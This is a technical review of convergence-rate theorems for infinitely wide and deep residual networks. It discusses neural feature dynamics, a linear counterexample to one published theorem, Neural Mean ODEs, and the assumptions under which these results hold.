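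The width rate is the best possible, because the untrained output has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{e\,q_0/n}$, or 0.016 at width 10,000 for $q_0=1$. The depth rate can probably be improved. In experiments with up to 12,288 layers, the depth error fell roughly like $1/L$ after the first few training steps. At infinite width, the first step gives exactly $\eta yq_0(1+1/L)^{L-1}$. This differs from the infinite-depth limit by an error of order $1/L$, and is 1.5% below it with 100 layers.

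Zhang and Hayou also trained linear networks along five paths, with width-to-depth ratios from 1/2 to 20. One task was a synthetic regression with 128 examples and 15 full-batch steps. The other was classifying simulated particle collisions from the HIGGS data set, with two passes through the data. The outputs differed between paths for small networks and approached a common value as the networks grew. The same happened over 10 steps with ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and two smooth variants of ReLU, although there is no theorem for these activations.

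### A correlation that survives infinite width

With a nonlinear activation, *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* applies Gaussian conditioning to the second forward pass. By then the network has used $W_l$ twice, in $W_l\varphi(Y_{l-1})$ and in $W_l^\top g_l$. Given these two products, the new update $W_l\varphi(Y^{(1)}_{l-1})$ splits into a part determined by the first forward update, a multiple of $g_l$, and fresh noise. The multiple of $g_l$ has the coefficient

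$$\frac{\big\langle W_l^\top g_l,\ \varphi(Y_{l-1}^{(1)})\big\rangle}{\|g_l\|^2} .$$

The corresponding coefficient vanishes as the width grows before training, but not after a training step, because $Y_{l-1}^{(1)}$ then includes gradients that contain $W_l^\top g_l$. Using independent backward matrices therefore gives the wrong limit at fixed depth.

Yao and colleagues estimate that this correlation contributes only order $1/L^2$ per layer, compared with $1/L$ for the drift. Its total effect would then vanish with depth. They propose a limit that leaves it out, called neural feature dynamics. After $k$ steps, a typical neuron follows

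$$d\tilde X^{(k)}_t=-\eta\sum_{i<k}\chi_i\,\mathbb E\big[\varphi(\tilde X^{(i)}_t)\varphi(\tilde X^{(k)}_t)\big]\,G^{(i)}_t\,dt+dN^{(k)}_t ,$$

where $\chi_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output at step $i$. The noises of different steps are correlated Brownian motions, with covariance $\mathbb E[\varphi(\tilde X^{(i)}_t)\varphi(\tilde X^{(k)}_t)]$ per unit of time. A similar equation governs the gradients $G^{(k)}$, whose noise is independent of the forward noise.

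The convergence theorem takes the width to infinity before the depth. It assumes that the system has a non-degenerate solution, meaning that the covariance matrices of the activations and of the gradients across training steps have eigenvalues bounded away from zero. The squared distance between the laws at finite and infinite depth is then at most of order $1/L$, and the mean square of the omitted correlation is at most of order $1/L^2$.

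The linear network is a counterexample to this theorem. The estimate includes only the drift that training added one layer earlier. But gradients reach every layer $j<l$ by passing back through layer $l$, so the drifts added in all earlier layers also contain $W_l^\top g_l$. Together, these roughly $l$ drifts raise the correlation from order $1/L^2$ to order $1/L$ per layer, the same order as the drift.

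To see the effect on the limit, write the full drift of a typical neuron after one step as $a(t)\,G_t\,dt$, with fresh noise. Each earlier drift returns to the neuron through the reused matrix, so

$$a(t)=\eta yq_0e^t+\int_0^ta(s)\,ds, \qquad a(t)=\eta yq_0(1+t)e^t .$$

The output after the step is $\int_0^1a(t)\,dt=e\,\eta yq_0$, which agrees with Zhang and Hayou. Neural feature dynamics keeps only the first term of $a$ and gives $(e-1)\,\eta yq_0$, which is 37% too small. At finite depth, the published correlation term gives the exact output for two layers, but for three layers it gives $1.63\,\eta yq_0$ instead of $1.78\,\eta yq_0$. Training the input matrix and the readout as well, as in the theorem, changes the two limits to $3e\,\eta yq_0$ and $2e\,\eta yq_0$. The identity activation satisfies the theorem's assumptions for this step, so the theorem cannot be correct as stated. A nonlinear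 network probably still has a limit, but its equation needs the extra drift.

On CIFAR-10, Yao and colleagues found that the errors after 30 epochs still decreased at a rate consistent with $1/L+1/n$. They also compared ordinary training with a decoupled version, whose backward pass uses an independent copy of the initial weights plus the same weight changes. At width 128, the two loss curves nearly coincided for residual networks with the factor $1/\sqrt L$, even at moderate depth. Without this factor, the curves stayed apart, and plain networks hardly trained.

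This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In a ReLU network with all weights trained, decoupling reduces how much the output changes in the first small step by 20% in the limit, and a difference of that size is hard to see in losses plotted on logarithmic axes. As for non-degeneracy, the smallest eigenvalues stayed positive in networks with four hidden layers and widths from 512 to 4,096, though they came close to zero at width 512.

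### Dynamical mean-field equations

Physicists describe such systems with dynamical mean-field theory, which Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers used for random recurrent networks. In 2023, Blake Bordelon and co-authors derived equations of this kind for training infinitely wide and deep residual networks. The equations couple the forward and backward processes through correlation functions and response functions. A response function measures how much perturbing one quantity changes another later in the computation. This type of effect produces the extra drift in the linear example.

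The derivation is not a proof. As *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* explains, the 2023 paper discusses convergence rates only heuristically, and a later paper by the same group uses a formal path-integral argument that takes the width to infinity before the depth, in proportion to the embedding dimension. The later paper covers more architectures and includes both SDE and ODE limits. The rigorous results with explicit rates for nonlinear networks are for the ODE case.

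### Why the factor 1/L gives an ODE

These results concern residual blocks with an inner layer of $M$ neurons and embedding dimension $D$:

$$Y_l=Y_{l-1}+\frac1{LM}\sum_{m=1}^Mw_{lm}\,\varphi\Big(\frac{\langle u_{lm},Y_{l-1}\rangle}{D}\Big).$$

The vectors $u_{lm}$ and $w_{lm}$ start with independent entries of mean zero and variance $D$. The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ embeds the input, and $W_{\text{out}}$ gives the output $W_{\text{out}}^\top Y_L/D$.

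Before training, the network adds $LM$ terms of mean zero to each coordinate, and their sum is of order $\sqrt{D/(LM)}$. For $L=64$, $M=16{,}384$ and $D=4{,}096$ this is about 0.06. If $D/(LM)$ tends to zero, the untrained network in the limit passes the embedded input on unchanged, without Brownian noise. A training step adds a multiple of the gradient to every $w_{lm}$. The entries of this update are of order 1, much smaller than the initial weights, but gradients in nearby layers are almost the same, so their contributions add up to a change of order 1 in the hidden state.

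The limit is therefore an ODE whose coefficients are averages over a typical neuron at depth $t$:

$$\frac{dY_t}{dt}=\mathbb E\Big[w_t\,\varphi\Big(\frac{\langle u_t,Y_t\rangle}{D}\Big)\Big].$$

The individual weights remain rough as functions of depth, but their average is smooth. In the linear case we can compute it after one step. Let $g$ be $D$ times the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state, which is the same in every layer before training. With suitably scaled learning rates,

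$$\frac{dY^{(1)}_t}{dt}=-2\eta\,\frac{\langle Y_0,Y_t^{(1)}\rangle}{D}\,g .$$

Half of this drift comes from the change in $w$ and half from the change in $u$. The change in $u$ contributes because it depends on the initial $w$, so the average of $w\langle w,g\rangle/D$ is $g$ rather than zero.

In *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, Chizat (2026) uses propagation of chaos to prove convergence to this equation, which he calls the Neural Mean ODE. The particles are the weights of the $LM$ inner neurons, which start independent and interact only through the forward and backward passes. Chizat couples each neuron to a copy that starts from the same weights but trains along the limiting path. If all neurons were such copies, the forward pass would be an Euler scheme with step $1/L$ that estimates its drift from random samples. He then shows by induction over the training steps that the actual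 neurons stay close to their copies.

For bounded, smooth blocks and fixed $D$, the error is of order

$$\frac1L+\frac1{\sqrt{LM}} .$$

The block width does not have to grow, because neighbouring layers have nearly the same hidden state and their neurons are averaged together. Even one neuron per block is enough if the network is deep. Chizat compares this with stochastic gradient descent, where $1/L$ would be the learning rate and $M$ the batch size. In a test with ten random training examples, $D=10$ and 100 training steps, the output error was close to $0.15/L+0.22/\sqrt{LM}$. With 100 inner neurons in total, this formula gives an error of 0.024 for 100 layers of one neuron each and 0.037 for ten layers of ten neurons each.

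If we multiply every block by a factor $\alpha$ and shrink the learning rate to match, the initial noise grows in proportion to $\alpha$. As long as $1\ll\alpha\ll\sqrt{LM}$, Chizat still obtains an ODE, with an error of order $1/\alpha+1/L+\alpha/\sqrt{LM}$. In this regime, each neuron's weights change so little that its block is effectively linear in them. When $\alpha$ reaches the order of $\sqrt{LM}$, the noise no longer averages out and the first forward pass follows an SDE. If block widths are proportional to $D$, an $\alpha$ of this order corresponds to the block factor $1/\sqrt L$. Experiments by Dey and colleagues suggest that, for blocks with two matrices, $1/\sqrt L$ is a worse choice than $1/L$ because nonlinear learning within each block is lost.

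### Outputs converge faster than hidden states

Chizat also tracks the embedding dimension for blocks with two matrices. With clipped gradients, the root mean square error of the hidden state is of order

$$\frac1L+\sqrt{\frac D{LM}} ,$$

provided that $D$ and $\log L$ are at most of order $M$. The clipping here applies to each neuron's contribution to the weight updates and to the backward pass. Without clipping in the backward pass, $D$ and $\log L$ may be at most of order $\sqrt M$. Chizat trained 2,100 networks of different shapes, and their errors followed the predicted rate closely as long as $D/(LM)$ was not large.

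*ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* lets $D$ grow as well, which adds an error of order $1/\sqrt D$. The coordinates of the hidden state then become independent copies of one process, whereas at fixed $D$ they are deterministic given $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$. In the paper's experiments, the hidden states converged at exactly this rate, but the outputs converged faster. The paper attributes this to the readout, which averages over $D$ coordinates. Most sampling errors of the hidden state are nearly independent of $W_{\text{out}}$, so they partly cancel in the average. The remaining error comes from the effect of pairs of errors on each other and is of order $D/(LM)$, the square of the error in the hidden state.

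Gibson and Reisinger (2026), in *Outputs Converge Faster than Hidden States in Trained Deep ResNets*, prove the faster rate for convex losses at fixed $D$. With Gaussian initial weights, the output error is at most of order

$$\frac1L+\frac1{\sqrt{LM}}+\frac D{LM} .$$

With 64 layers, $M=16{,}384$ and $D=4{,}096$, the bound, ignoring constants, is 0.078 for the hidden state and 0.021 for the output.

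Their proof measures the error of the hidden state only along certain directions. In one fixed direction, the sampling error is of order $1/\sqrt{LM}$, but errors from earlier training steps return through other directions. Gibson and Reisinger show that it is enough to track errors along the limiting hidden states, the limiting gradients and the directions that the readout uses, because these errors depend only on each other and on squares of errors. A layer's weights also influence the path along which the layer trains. To handle this, they compare the path with that of the network without the layer.

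The theorem uses the curvature of the loss to measure the distance between outputs. For squared error, this is the usual root mean square distance. For cross-entropy, the standard loss of language models, it is a distance between the predicted probabilities, so unlikely tokens contribute little to it. Initial weights drawn from other smooth distributions add terms with a factor $\sqrt{\log D}$. The theorem excludes weights that take only the values $\pm\sqrt D$.

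| Result | Network and factor | What converges | Error, up to constants and logarithms | Shape condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Hayou | Linear, $1/\sqrt L$ | Output | $n^{-1/2}+L^{-1/2}$ | None |
| Chizat | Two-matrix blocks, $1/L$ | Hidden state, fixed $D$ | $L^{-1}+\sqrt{D/(LM)}$ | $D,\ \log L\lesssim M$ |
| *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* | Two-matrix blocks, $1/L$ | Hidden state and output, $D\to\infty$ | $L^{-1}+\sqrt{D/(LM)}+D^{-1/2}$ | $D,\ \log L\lesssim M$ |
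| Gibson and Reisinger | Two-matrix blocks, $1/L$ | Output, fixed $D$ | $L^{-1}+(LM)^{-1/2}+D/(LM)$ | $D\lesssim M$ and $D\lesssim LM^{2/3}$ |

These rates also suggest how to divide a fixed number of parameters $P$, which is proportional to $LMD$. A larger $D$ reduces the term $D^{-1/2}$ but leaves fewer neurons to average over. For hidden states, the best total error is of order $P^{-1/6}$, with $D$ of order $P^{1/3}$. For outputs, it is of order $P^{-1/5}$, with $D$ of order $P^{2/5}$. Halving the error therefore takes 32 times as many parameters for outputs and 64 times as many for hidden states. With the smallest depth that reaches the output rate, $D$ and $M$ grow like $L^2$. Large language models also grow faster in width than in depth. The output calculation is partly conjectural, because Gibson and Reisinger only sketch how to combine their theorem with the limit of large $D$.

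### A simpler form of the limit

*ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* describes the large-$D$ limit as a dynamical mean-field system, in which each training step depends on the covariances and responses of all earlier steps. *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs* (Chaintron, Chizat and Maass, 2026) shows that the same limit is ordinary gradient descent on a Neural Mean ODE with Gaussian initial weights.

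The reason is that rotating the $D$-dimensional space does not change the distribution of Gaussian weights, so averages over them have no preferred direction of their own. The hidden state of the Mean ODE therefore stays in the space spanned by the columns of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$. With ten input and five output coordinates, this space has at most 15 dimensions, however large $D$ is. Only the angles between the random columns depend on $D$, and they differ from right angles by order $1/\sqrt D$, which explains the error of that size.

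Gaussian integration by parts connects the two descriptions. Applying it to the averaged drift gives the response terms of the mean-field equations. In the linear example with two-matrix blocks, the response term is the half of the drift that comes from training $u$.

Chaintron and colleagues also remove the separate conditions on the block width. Up to logarithmic factors, it is enough that $L$ and $D$ grow and $D/(LM)$ tends to zero, so $M=1$ is allowed even with growing $D$. They credit GPT-6 Astra, an AI model from OpenAI, with finding the argument that removes the condition $D\lesssim M$. For data with many dimensions, the error depends on how much of the variance lies in a few directions. If $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance that describes the initial embeddings, the part of the error that comes from finite $D$ is of order

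$$\min_r\Big[\Big(\sum_{j>r}\lambda_j\Big)^{1/2}+\sqrt{\frac rD}\,\Big].$$

A network with a small embedding dimension thus represents only the leading directions accurately.

The logarithms in their theorem can greatly weaken the bound. After $K$ steps, the term $\sqrt{D/(LM)}$ is multiplied by $t^{(K+2)/2}$, where $t$ is the logarithm of a quantity that grows with $L$, $M$ and the required confidence. For ten steps, the shape above and a failure probability of 1%, $t$ is about 25 even without its unspecified constant, and the factor is more than 200 million. The bound of Gibson and Reisinger has no logarithm of $L$ or $M$, and the powers of its logarithmic factors do not grow as training continues.

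### What the theorems hold fixed

All these theorems assume a fixed number of training steps as the network grows. Their constants may increase exponentially or faster with that number, so the theorems do not cover training that continues until the loss stops falling. The numerical evidence extends somewhat further into training, since the loss in Chizat's small test was close to zero after 100 steps.

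The optimiser is some form of gradient descent with learning rates scaled for the limit. Yao and colleagues study stochastic gradient descent with one example per step, and most of the other proofs use full-batch gradient descent. Chizat's method for smooth blocks extends to any update rule that is a Lipschitz function of the gradients of the individual examples. This includes Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, if the variance of its batch gradients stays bounded away from zero.

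Zhang and Hayou's mean-square result requires clipping because of rare explosions. Chizat believes that similar explosions rule out bounds on the expected error for two-matrix blocks. His theorem and Gibson and Reisinger's therefore give bounds that hold with high probability instead.

The data also stay fixed. Several proofs treat a single training example and extend to a finite set with worse constants. In *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, these constants grow faster than exponentially with the number of examples. The bound of Chaintron and colleagues does not depend on this number, and their theorem also covers gradient descent on an entire data distribution.

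The theorems are still most restrictive about the type of block. Zhang and Hayou's proof requires linear blocks with one matrix. The results with the factor $1/L$ allow nonlinear blocks with two matrices but need smooth activations, which excludes the ReLU. Attention has a similar structure when the dimension of the queries and keys stays fixed, and Chizat describes how the analysis would carry over with heads in place of inner neurons. None of the theorems with explicit rates covers a complete transformer with normalisation layers.
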